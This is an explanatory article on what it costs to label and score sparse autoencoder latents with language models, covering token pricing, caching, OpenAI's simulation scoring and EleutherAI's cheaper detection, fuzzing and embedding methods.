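# The cost of automatically labelling and scoring the latents of large sparse dictionaries

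## What has to be paid for when a latent is labelled

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to rewrite that activity in terms people can interpret. For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer of the language model computes an activation vector of several thousand numbers. The individual entries of this vector, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. The autoencoder expresses this vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a latent, which many papers call a "feature".

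In the common form that *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer vector h, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from it:

```
h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec
```

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. The function σ is often one that replaces negative values with zero. The quantity that training minimises is

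```
‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁
```

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total size of the entries in h, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term drives most entries of h to zero. Each entry is the activation of one latent on that token, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction which that latent contributes.

There are many latents to label partly because each layer of a model needs its own dictionary. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. That makes 5.5 million latents for one mid-sized model. They also found that latents from larger dictionaries were easier to describe accurately, which is a reason to make each dictionary bigger.

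Training gives each latent a row number and a direction, but no label. The average counts that Paulo and colleagues list for these dictionaries add up to roughly 1,800 active latents per token across Gemma's 42 layers, so someone looking up what Gemma represents at one token would get about 1,800 row numbers. To use them, a person needs a label for each latent, which is a short description in ordinary language of what it responds to or does. At five minutes per latent, labelling all 5.5 million by hand would take one person more than 200 working years. Language models therefore do most of the labelling, and running them costs money.

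### From running the model to serving the labels

The first step is to run the subject model, whose activations the dictionary decomposes, over a large body of text. A team then passes the activation vectors through the encoder and records where each latent is non-zero. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text in stretches of 256 tokens. The choice of text matters because a latent that never activates in the sample cannot be labelled this way, whatever the budget for the later stages. In their sample, an average of 15% of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. On the Pile, which is closer to the dictionaries' training data, the figures fell to 1% and 15%.

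Next the team selects activating contexts for each latent: short stretches of text on which it is non-zero. This costs little because it takes sorting and sampling but no calls to a language model, yet the choice of contexts affects the label a good deal. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method OpenAI published in 2023 for neurons, which ran 50,000 texts through the model and kept the 20 with the highest activations. Top examples tend to produce narrow labels. For one latent, Paulo and colleagues got a label about buffers as things that separate or protect, while a broader sample also brought in colloquial uses such as "buff" and the name Buffy. A model using the broader label picked out the latent's contexts with 93% accuracy, against 74% with the narrow one. For another latent, the top examples worked better, giving a clear label about food (89%), while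 the broad sample gave a confused one about prepositions and articles (54%).

The explainer is the language model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues send it 40 contexts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a different prompt, with ten documents that activate the latent and ten that do not. The second prompt gives the explainer examples of what the latent ignores, but whole documents can be far longer than 32 tokens, and all of that text has to be paid for.

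An explainer will return a fluent sentence for almost any latent, so a scorer model is needed to test how well the label predicts the latent's behaviour on further contexts. The scorer may pick out which contexts activate the latent (detection), judge whether the tokens marked in a context are the ones that activate it (fuzzing), or predict an activation for every token (simulation). In one detection test by Paulo and colleagues, the median label scored 0.74, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.51. A quarter of the real labels scored below 0.63, and without scores a user could not tell these from the good ones.

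The last expense is storing the labels, scores and example contexts and serving them to users through a website or a database. The labels take up little space. Forty contexts of 32 tokens, with their activation values, take up perhaps 10 kilobytes per latent, or 10 gigabytes per million latents.

### The cost formula

These stages add up as follows:

```
total = collection + N × (e + m × s) + hosting per month
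```

Here N is the number of latents, e the cost of writing one label, m the number of contexts on which the scorer tests each label, and s the cost of scoring one context.

The cost of collection depends mainly on the size of the subject model and the amount of text. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 18 billion operations per token for Gemma 2 9B. With activation vectors of 3,584 entries and 5.5 million latents, the encoders need another 39 billion operations per token, about twice as many as the model itself. The cost of collection therefore grows with N when a team runs every dictionary at once, but it is still very small here. An Nvidia H100 processor running at a third of its peak speed would process 10 million tokens in about half an hour, which costs about $1 at the rental price of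 $2 an hour that Erdil assumes. This estimate leaves out disk space, data transfer and failed runs. For much larger subject models, the cost is no longer trivial.

The cost of explaining and scoring grows in direct proportion to N, the number of latents. It does not depend on the size of the subject model, because the explainer and the scorer handle only text and activation values. Forty snippets cost the same to process whether they come from a model with one billion parameters or one trillion. Hosting is a monthly cost for as long as anyone wants to look up the labels, and it also grows with N because each latent has its own contexts.

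### What providers charge for tokens

Both e and s depend on token prices, unless a team runs the explainer and scorer on its own hardware. Providers bill separately for input tokens, which make up the prompt, and output tokens, which the model writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for high-volume work, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives $2 and $10 for the larger GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models' output tokens cost five times as much as their input tokens.

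The difference comes from the hardware. A language model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and then writes its answer one token at a time, with a full run of the model for each new token, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. In every run the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory. For short contexts on a single processor, Erdil gives the time per token as the larger of two quantities:

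```
processor-seconds per token = max( p × P / (b × B),  2 × P / C )
```

P is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the number of requests processed together, B the processor's memory bandwidth and C its arithmetic speed. Per token, fetching the weights takes P × p / (B × b) and the arithmetic takes 2 × P / C. These times are equal when b = p × C / (2 × B), which is about 300 for an H100 with 16-bit weights. A 3,000-token prompt exceeds that number on its own, because all its tokens share one fetch. To generate output as efficiently, the provider must process about 300 requests at once. Even then, each request has its own stored intermediate results, which the processor must reread at every step and cannot share between requests.

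Output and input tokens differ more in measured time and energy than in price. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that on small devices running models that handle images and text, each extra output token takes at least ten times as long as an extra input token. *The Cost of Context* (2026) reports that an output token uses about 850 times as much energy as an input token in vLLM, a widely used serving program, with prompts of 1,000 tokens. Commercial providers presumably get the price ratio down to five by decoding many customers' requests together.

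This price structure suits labelling because the prompts are long and the answers short, but it no longer does if the explainer reasons at length before answering. When Paulo and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to reason step by step, the labels took much more computing time to produce and were not significantly better.

Two discounts matter for this work. The simpler one is for batches, sets of requests that the customer submits together and whose results come back within 24 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI both halve their prices for these. Anthropic's *Batch processing* guide gives a limit of 100,000 requests per batch, and OpenAI's *Batch API* guide gives a limit of 50,000. Nobody needs a latent's label within seconds, so there is little reason to pay full price.

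The other discount is prompt caching. When many prompts begin with the same text, the provider can save the intermediate results for that opening and reuse them. The match must be exact from the first token onward, so a team puts its fixed instructions and worked examples first and the material about each latent last. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store an opening and 0.1 times to reuse it. Over ten requests, the shared opening then costs 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of 10 times. The opening must be at least 1,024 tokens long on OpenAI's recent models and, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, at least 512 on Haiku 5.5.

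### One latent, then a million

A hypothetical latent might activate on reports of late trains, cancelled flights and lost parcels. The explainer's prompt contains 40 snippets with their activation values, plus instructions and worked examples, which come to about 3,000 input tokens in total. The explainer returns 100 tokens. At Haiku 5.5's full price, the input costs $0.0003 and the output $0.00005, so e is $0.00035.

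Each scoring call carries five contexts. Suppose it has 650 tokens of fixed instructions and examples, 300 tokens for the label and the contexts, and 10 tokens of output. The call costs $0.0001, so s, the cost per context, is $0.00002. Scoring a label on five contexts costs less than a third as much as writing it, while scoring it on 100 costs almost six times as much. The two costs are equal at e/s = 17.5 contexts.

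For a million such latents the bill looks like this:

| Contexts scored per latent (m) | Writing the labels | Scoring them | Both | Scoring's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $350 | $100 | $450 | 22% |
| 20 | $350 | $400 | $750 | 53% |
| 100 | $350 | $2,000 | $2,350 | 85% |

The $350 is in the same range as the one published estimate, from Paulo and colleagues, who put their own labelling at $200 per million latents. Their figure looks too low. Their scoring prices for Llama 3.1 70B work out at about 34 cents per million tokens, and at that rate the 1,280 tokens of snippets in each prompt would cost about $435 per million latents, before any instructions.

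Five contexts per label (m = 5) are too few to measure the accuracy of a single label precisely. If a label's true accuracy is 0.74, the standard error of its score is about 0.2 with five contexts, which is nearly the whole gap between that label and a random one at 0.51. With 100 contexts it falls to about 0.04. Because the error shrinks with the square root of m, halving it takes four times as many contexts and costs four times as much. A small m can still be enough to estimate the average quality of a whole dictionary, because the errors largely cancel out over a million labels.

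Batch processing halves every figure in the table, so the shares stay the same. Caching mostly reduces the cost of scoring, where about two thirds of each prompt is the same every time. The saving depends on how often the provider finds the stored opening of the prompt. In batches, Anthropic offers caching only on a best-effort basis, with typical hit rates between 30% and 98%. The $2,000 for scoring on 100 contexts falls to about $860 at a 98% hit rate, but only to about $1,880 at 30%, because each miss is charged the higher price for storing the opening again. Below a hit rate of roughly 22%, caching would cost more than it saves.

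The same 650-token opening is too short for OpenAI's cache, but OpenAI says that lengthening such a prompt can make it cheaper. If extra examples brought the opening up to 1,024 tokens and it were reused enough, it would cost as much per call as 102 ordinary tokens.

The choice of model affects the cost more than any of these discounts. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much as Haiku 5.5 for both input and output, so the same million labels would cost $14,000 to write and $80,000 to score on 100 contexts each. The monthly term is easier to overlook, but at an assumed $100 a month, hosting the million latents for a year would cost $1,200. That is slightly more than the batch price of using Haiku to write every label and score it on 100 contexts.

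## How OpenAI labelled GPT-2's neurons and scored the labels by simulation

Automatic labelling on a large scale began in May 2023, with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They labelled all 307,200 of its feed-forward neurons, 6,400 in each of 48 layers. Teams with sparse dictionaries later adopted the procedure for latents. Paulo and colleagues mention that Anthropic used a similar approach on the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

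### From text excerpts to a label

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, reran the method with OpenAI's code and described how it selects text. OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 then received the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token.

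In their summary, cited earlier, Atkinson and Feucht put the number of top excerpts in the prompt at 20, but five is more likely. OpenAI's format uses about four prompt tokens for each token of text, so 20 excerpts would take up about 5,120 tokens, and Lee and colleagues measured an average of only 2,338 for the whole prompt.

The format is bulky because it puts every token on its own line, followed by a tab and the neuron's activation. The activations are whole numbers from 0 to 10, scaled so that 10 is the neuron's highest value. For a neuron that responds to "stop" after "don't", a few lines might look like this:

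```
please   0
don      0
't       1
stop     10
```

OpenAI gave GPT-4 some worked examples with finished labels, then had it write a short label for the new neuron. OpenAI found that scores improved with a further round, in which GPT-4 proposes possible counterexamples, GPT-2 processes them, and GPT-4 revises the label based on the activations. Each such round adds to the cost because it requires more calls.

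### Predicting the activations from the label

To test a label, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 again, this time as a simulator that predicted the neuron's activation on each token of excerpts the explainer had not received. The simulator's prompt contained instructions, worked examples of other neurons, the label, and the new text.

The prediction for a token is an average over the simulator's possible answers. If p_k is the probability that the simulator assigns to the answer k, the predicted activation s is

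```
s = Σ (k × p_k) / Σ p_k,    k = 0, 1, ..., 10
```

With a probability of 0.5 on the answer 0, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 10, the prediction is 4.4. A single whole-number answer would lose the information that the simulator was torn between "inactive" and "very active". The label's score is the correlation between the predictions s and the true activations a over all the tokens:

```
score = cov(s, a) / (sd(s) × sd(a))
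```

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the predictions can run from 0 to 10 even though the neuron's real activations are on a different scale.

Bills and colleagues also had a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 in place of the real ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

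```
ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)
```

D(simulated) is the average difference between GPT-2's normal next-token probabilities and those it produces when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones. D(mean) is the same difference when the neuron is fixed at its average value. A label scores above zero only if its simulated activations preserve GPT-2's behaviour better than that constant does. This test requires extra runs of GPT-2 after the simulation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

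Cost also influenced which excerpts Bills and colleagues scored. Most neurons are seldom active on random text, so a small random sample may contain no activation worth predicting. They therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. This mixture became standard for simulation, and Paulo and colleagues describe it as a cheap way to reduce noise, but one that introduces a bias. Simulating hundreds of excerpts per latent instead would have been too expensive.

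### Most of the labels scored poorly

OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI judged most of these neurons not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the thousand highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the first few layers. Scores were lower in deeper layers and when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger subject models.

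Lee and colleagues relabelled a random sample of neurons with GPT-4 and OpenAI's prompt, and the average score was 0.12. Among neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35, the average was 0.23. Their simulator was a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and neurons chosen for a high score tend to score lower on a second test, so the drop does not mean that OpenAI's figures were wrong.

Part of the trouble was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In one experiment, Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to describe, instead of labelling individual neurons. They alternately relabelled a direction and adjusted it to fit the label. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.718 for these directions, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search optimised the score directly, which inflates the first number. Even so, GPT-4 could evidently describe some directions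 well, and researchers hoped to find such directions with sparse dictionaries.

High-scoring labels could also be inaccurate. The 2023 paper *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited the labels of OpenAI's best-scoring 0.6% of neurons, roughly 1,800. Their precision was 0.64, so more than a third of the activations they predicted did not occur.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), a later OpenAI paper, uses a neuron from the 2023 work to explain how a label that is too broad can still score well. The neuron activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet a label that covers every "stop" gets a high score. The label has good recall because it covers nearly all the real activations. Its precision is poor, but this barely affects the score, because "stop" nearly always follows "don't" or "can't" in the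 top excerpts, and a handful of random excerpts will rarely contain the word.

### Why simulation is expensive

A simulator has to make a prediction for every token, while a simpler test needs only one answer per excerpt. There are several ways to get these predictions from a language model, and the cost depends a good deal on which ones the provider allows.

The token-by-token version sends a separate prompt for each token, so a 64-token excerpt takes 64 calls. Each call repeats the instructions, the worked examples and the excerpt up to that token. The simulator replies with one token, and the program reads the probabilities of the possible answers.

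The all-at-once version needs only one call per excerpt. Its prompt lists all the tokens, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position in its prompt, so the program can look up the probability of each number from 0 to 10 at each "unknown". In the worked examples, the activations change from "unknown" to real numbers partway through, which makes a number a plausible continuation at any point. The simulator generates no text, so there is no output to pay for.

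This trick requires the provider to return the log-probabilities the model computes for the prompt's tokens. Paulo and colleagues note that the providers of the strongest closed models do not return these. Without them, a researcher has to use the token-by-token version, which Paulo and colleagues estimate costs five to seven times as much. Even that version needs probabilities for the token that the simulator generates. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as a simulator in 2023 because OpenAI's API did not return token probabilities for it.

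The simulator can also copy out the tokens and write a number next to each, which works with any chat model. OpenAI's released code includes a version of this method. It doesn't average over possible answers, and every prediction adds output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. If the simulator miscopies the text, the code sets all the predictions for that excerpt to zero, so a good label may score lower because of a copying error.

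Researchers who run an open model themselves can still use the all-at-once version. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which looks for ways to predict scores without using the label, ran 11,590 sequences through such a simulator in 2 hours and 10 minutes on one Nvidia H200 GPU. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, simulating five sequences for each of a million latents would cost about $2,800. The GPU was busy only 4.6% of the time because the serving program spent the rest handling log-probabilities on the CPU, so a better implementation could be much cheaper.

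The method can also fail if the program keeps too few tokens. In a trial with 100 of OpenAI's sequences, the program kept the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and 21 sequences failed because at some position none of the 20 was a number. The full run kept the top 100, which made failures less common, though 88 sequences still failed.

Simulation is still used, though the name now covers different tests. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses it as one of four scores, with Google's Gemini Flash as the scorer. The paper describes the predictions as token-level, but the scorer is prompted for only one number per text. This requires far less output than predicting a value for each token, but it does not test whether the label identifies the right token.

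### Where the $96,000 comes from

The best-known price for simulation comes from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works. In July 2024 it measured simulation on five excerpts per latent, with the simulator writing its predictions in JSON, a structured text format. This took an average of 24,075 input tokens and 1,598 output tokens. EleutherAI's totals fit a price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which gives:

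```
input:    24,075 × $3  / 1,000,000 = $0.0722
output:    1,598 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.0240
total per latent                   = $0.0962
```

A million latents therefore cost about $96,000. Three quarters of that pays for input, which is more than 4,800 tokens per excerpt. EleutherAI estimated the cost at $4,700 with the much cheaper GPT-4o mini.

Writing the labels with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3,400 per million latents, so testing a label on five excerpts cost 28 times as much as producing it. Simulation was also slower. With a compressed version of the open model Llama 3 70B on one graphics card, simulating five excerpts took 74 seconds, while writing a label took three. EleutherAI attributes part of the delay to the software that forced the output into valid JSON.

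EleutherAI also wrote that "prior methods" would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million latents of GPT-2, but didn't show the calculation. Its own measurements give about $149,000, of which $144,000 is for simulation and about $5,000 is for writing the labels. The higher estimate may have assumed seven simulated excerpts per latent instead of five, which would bring the total close to $200,000, but this is a guess. The simulation cost of $96,000 per million latents is the better figure to use because anyone can recompute it from the token counts.

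Prices have since fallen a lot. At the full price of Claude Haiku 5.5, the same tokens would cost about $3,200 per million latents, or $1,600 in a batch. At full price, simulation would still cost about nine times as much as the $350 for writing the labels with Haiku in the earlier example. With 100 excerpts per latent, it would cost $64,000.

Caching would reduce the cost, since Paulo and colleagues estimate that about 83% of the input in the all-at-once version is reusable. If the same share of EleutherAI's prompts were reusable and reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the $96,000 would fall to roughly $42,000. More than half of that would be for output, which caching does not make cheaper.

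### A shorter prompt for the explainer

Lee and colleagues tried to save money on the explanation prompt by keeping each excerpt as normal text and marking the strongly activating tokens in one of four ways. The Summary format lists these tokens after the excerpt, and Highlight puts square brackets around them in the text. The other two formats combine these ideas, and one of them also gives the activation values.

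| Prompt | Tokens | Average score, GPT-3.5 labels | Average score, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 |
| Highlight and summary | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 |
| The same with activation values | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, all four shorter prompts gave better labels than the original. Five of the authors also rated labels without knowing which prompt had produced them, and the labels from Summary averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the original. With GPT-4 the differences were not statistically significant. A stronger explainer can apparently handle the awkward format, so the benefit of a shorter prompt with GPT-4 is that it costs less.

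How much the Summary prompt saves overall depends on which model writes the labels. Lee and colleagues list their costs per 1,000 neurons for all five prompts together: $2.50 for labels from GPT-3.5, $200 for labels from GPT-4, and $80 for simulation with GPT-3.5. Splitting the labelling costs in proportion to prompt length and the simulation costs equally gives a rough cost for each prompt. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, OpenAI's prompt costs about $17 per 1,000 neurons, and switching to Summary saves about 50 cents, because $16 of the cost is simulation. With GPT-4 writing the labels, the switch cuts the cost from about $87 to $45. At the same rate, labelling all 307,200 neurons once with GPT-4 and OpenAI's prompt would cost about $22,000 before any scoring.

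Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents and their labels, still listed a modified version of OpenAI's format in 2025. This version adds the output tokens that the latent promotes most and prompts the explainer for more concise labels.

### Token patterns instead of prose

By 2024 OpenAI had a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Simulating just five excerpts per latent would have cost about $1.5 million at EleutherAI's measured rate. Gao and colleagues, who trained the dictionary, were more concerned about precision, which they called "extremely expensive" to evaluate with GPT-4 as the simulator.

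To catch the overly broad label for the "don't stop" neuron, a scorer needs excerpts where "stop" appears without "don't" or "can't". If one random excerpt in 1,000 contains the word, finding 20 of them by simulating random text would take 20,000 excerpts, or about $385 for a single latent at the Claude 3.5 Sonnet price. Gao and colleagues expect overly broad labels to become a more serious problem as dictionaries grow, because their latents become rarer and more specific.

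They turned to Neuron to Graph, a method that Alex Foote and colleagues had introduced in 2023, and improved it. It describes a latent by a collection of short token patterns, in which some positions may be wildcards that match anything. The program builds the patterns from up to 16 places where the latent is active:

1. It shortens the text from the left until it has the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
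2. It replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a meaningless padding token. If the latent stays active, that position becomes a wildcard.
3. It inserts a padding token at the beginning to check whether the latent depends on the absolute position in the text.

For the "stop" neuron, the result might be the patterns "don't stop" and "can't stop". Recall is measured on another 16 activations. Precision takes little compute to measure because a computer can search a large body of text for the patterns without calling a language model.

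The method avoids the cost of an explainer model, but it runs the subject model many times. With excerpts of 64 tokens, steps 1 and 2 process at most about 100,000 tokens per latent. For GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, that should cost less than $100 per million latents on a rented H100. Unlike the cost of a prose label, this cost grows with the size of the subject model. For a model 1,000 times as large, it would be tens of thousands of dollars.

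The quality of the patterns varied widely. Gao and colleagues show one latent whose patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another whose patterns had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. On GPT-2 small, the patterns worked best for dictionaries with many latents, few of them active at once. Gao and colleagues also replaced the latents' real activations with values predicted from the patterns and measured how well GPT-2 then predicted text. The patterns preserved more of the model's performance than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent tokens.

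Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures only very simple patterns. For the hypothetical latent that responds to late trains, cancelled flights and lost parcels, it would return a list of phrases from the 16 examples and miss any report of a delay that was worded differently. They hoped for explanations that could express more than token patterns but still take little enough compute to simulate on a lot of text.

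## EleutherAI's cheaper scoring methods and their prices

EleutherAI kept OpenAI's prose labels but looked for cheaper ways to test them. Paulo and colleagues developed five scoring methods that don't require predicting an activation for every token, and released them with their labelling code as a library called delphi. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, describes delphi as the current standard for labelling latents, so delphi's token counts are a reasonable guide to what other teams pay.

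As described earlier, Llama 3.1 70B labels each latent with a short description based on 40 activating contexts of 32 tokens each. Paulo and colleagues expect contexts this short to fail for latents that depend on longer passages. Longer contexts would have required fewer examples or a more expensive explainer, and they reasoned that cheap scoring would identify the bad labels anyway.

### The label as a yes-or-no classifier

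Simulation tests whether a label predicts how strongly a latent responds to each token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this detail is unnecessary in a sparse dictionary. A latent is zero on nearly all text, so predicting only whether it is active, and using its average non-zero value when it is, would capture most of its variation. They therefore treat the label as a classifier that should separate contexts that activate the latent from those that do not.

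Detection scoring applies this idea to whole contexts. For their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues took 100 activating contexts per latent, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 contexts on which the latent was zero. The program shuffles the contexts and sends them to the scorer five at a time, preceded by instructions, worked examples and the label. If the label is "delays to trains, flights and parcels" and only the first and last of the five contexts mention a delay, the scorer should return [1,0,0,0,1]. The score is the proportion of correct answers, and guessing gives about 0.5.

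Fuzzing scoring works the same way but also tests whether the label fits specific tokens. Each context has some tokens marked with double angle brackets, and the scorer judges whether all of them fit the label. In correct examples, the marked tokens are the ones that activated the latent. The version EleutherAI described in July 2024 made incorrect examples by marking randomly chosen inactive tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens. A scorer might judge by how the marks are placed instead of by the label.

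In those early experiments, the scorer was very bad at spotting wrongly marked examples. It must have improved by the later paper, where the median fuzzing accuracy was 0.76. If half the examples were wrongly marked, the scorer had to reject at least half of those to reach 0.76.

Fuzzing and detection can give the same label very different scores. One latent in Gemma 2 9B activates on "is needed" and similar phrases, and its label described linking verbs that introduce more information about a subject, often in formal prose. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked verbs matched the description, but only 0.43 on detection, because many ordinary sentences contain such a verb. Running both tests costs about twice as much as running one, but it reveals labels that identify the right tokens without describing enough of the context.

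Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a yes-or-no test can leave a rare latent's label untested, because a uniform random sample of contexts may include none that activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by deliberately choosing contexts that activate it.

Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive contexts makes a label's precision look higher than it would be on ordinary text. Suppose a latent is active in one context out of 1,000, and a scorer using its label finds 90% of these contexts but wrongly accepts 5% of the others. The label's accuracy on a balanced test is 0.925. In 100,000 ordinary contexts, the scorer would pick 90 correctly and about 5,000 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of its choices would be right.

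Random inactive contexts also make the test too easy, because they rarely contain the word that would expose an overly broad label, as with OpenAI's "don't stop" neuron. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder contexts from latents with similar directions in the dictionary, and they mention earlier work in which many labels were not specific enough to distinguish such latents. Harder contexts use no more scorer tokens than random ones, but finding them is an extra step.

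### Scoring without a written answer

Two of the methods don't ask the scorer for an answer at all. Surprisal scoring uses a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and measures whether the label makes a context easier to predict. For a context x, the program calculates

```
v(x) = log p(x | label) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")
```

where p is the probability that the model gives to the text. A label about delays should make a report of a cancelled flight more probable and leave a recipe about as probable as before. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen activating context has a higher v than a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 means that the label is useless and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

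Paulo and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B for this and gave no price. The model processes every context twice, once with the label and once with the placeholder. The program also needs log-probabilities for the prompt, which rules out the same closed models that cannot run all-at-once simulation.

Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. An embedding model turns the label and each context into vectors, and the program ranks the contexts by their cosine similarity to the label. It then calculates the score from this ranking as it does for surprisal. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with seven billion did not give significantly better scores.

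Embedding scoring works poorly when a latent responds to a word's function instead of the text's topic. One label described logical operators and conjunctions, and its latent activated on "plus" in sentences about building costs and potato bread. The label scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, below chance, because those sentences have little in common with a description of conjunctions. A label about movement and progression scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation, because the simulator failed to predict which words activated the latent, although most of the activating sentences mentioned movement.

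### Testing a latent's effect on the output

Intervention scoring is meant for latents that are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that comes before it. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma that promotes words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the preceding text. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection.

The method takes 40 prompts per latent, ten for writing the label and 30 for scoring it, and cuts each one off at the first token that activates the latent. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the ten prompts with the tokens whose probabilities rise most when the program adds the latent's direction to Gemma's activations. For scoring, Gemma continues each of the other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the added direction. The scorer, also an 8B model, then calculates how probable the label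 is after each text:

```
S = average of [ log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | normal text) ]
```

A strong enough push can make any latent look interpretable by forcing the model to repeat one word. The program therefore adjusts the strength of the push for each latent by trial and error until the change in Gemma's next-token probabilities is within 10% of a fixed target.

Intervention scores were clearly higher for trained dictionaries than for random ones, and slightly higher for latents with low fuzzing scores. This supports the idea that some seemingly uninterpretable latents have an understandable effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues gave no price for this method either. With ten attempts to find the right intervention strength, Gemma would process about 25,000 tokens per latent. That would cost roughly $800 per million latents on H100s at $2 an hour, excluding the scorer's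 runs. This is cheap for Gemma, but unlike the cost of detection and fuzzing, it grows with the size of the subject model.

### Agreement with human ratings

To find out which scores to trust, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels on a total of 700 contexts, using a scale from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). They averaged each label's ratings over at least five contexts and compared the rankings with those from the automatic scores. They also measured how well the automatic methods agreed with one another on 800 labels.

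| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings | Rank correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | – |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With only 81 labels, each correlation with the human ratings has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so the order of the top three methods is uncertain. The gap between them and the bottom two is probably real. The rating scale may also favor fuzzing, because raters gave labels the top mark for describing the right tokens.

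The result still supports the cheaper methods, because fuzzing and detection agreed with people at least nearly as closely as simulation did. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both, and suggest embedding scores for quick experiments and for roughly separating good labels from bad ones.

### What 100 contexts cost

The following table shows how many tokens Paulo and colleagues counted for scoring one latent on 100 contexts, and the price they calculated for 100,000 latents. The numbers in brackets are input tokens that a provider could cache, but the prices include no discount for caching.

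| Method | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 (11,900) | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 (14,200) | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 (87,500) | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 (451,000) | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring needs about 4,000 tokens per latent. Scoring 100,000 latents costs about $50 at the $0.13 per million tokens that Paulo and colleagues assume.

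The savings come from shorter prompts and from putting five contexts in each call. A detection call has about 850 input tokens and 12 output tokens, so it uses about 170 input tokens per context, compared with 1,049 for all-at-once simulation. The contexts make up less than a fifth of the text the scorer processes. Most of the rest is the same instructions and worked examples, repeated in all 20 calls. Putting 20 contexts in each fuzzing call would reduce the repeated text from 14,200 tokens to 3,550, though the scorer might make more mistakes with a longer list.

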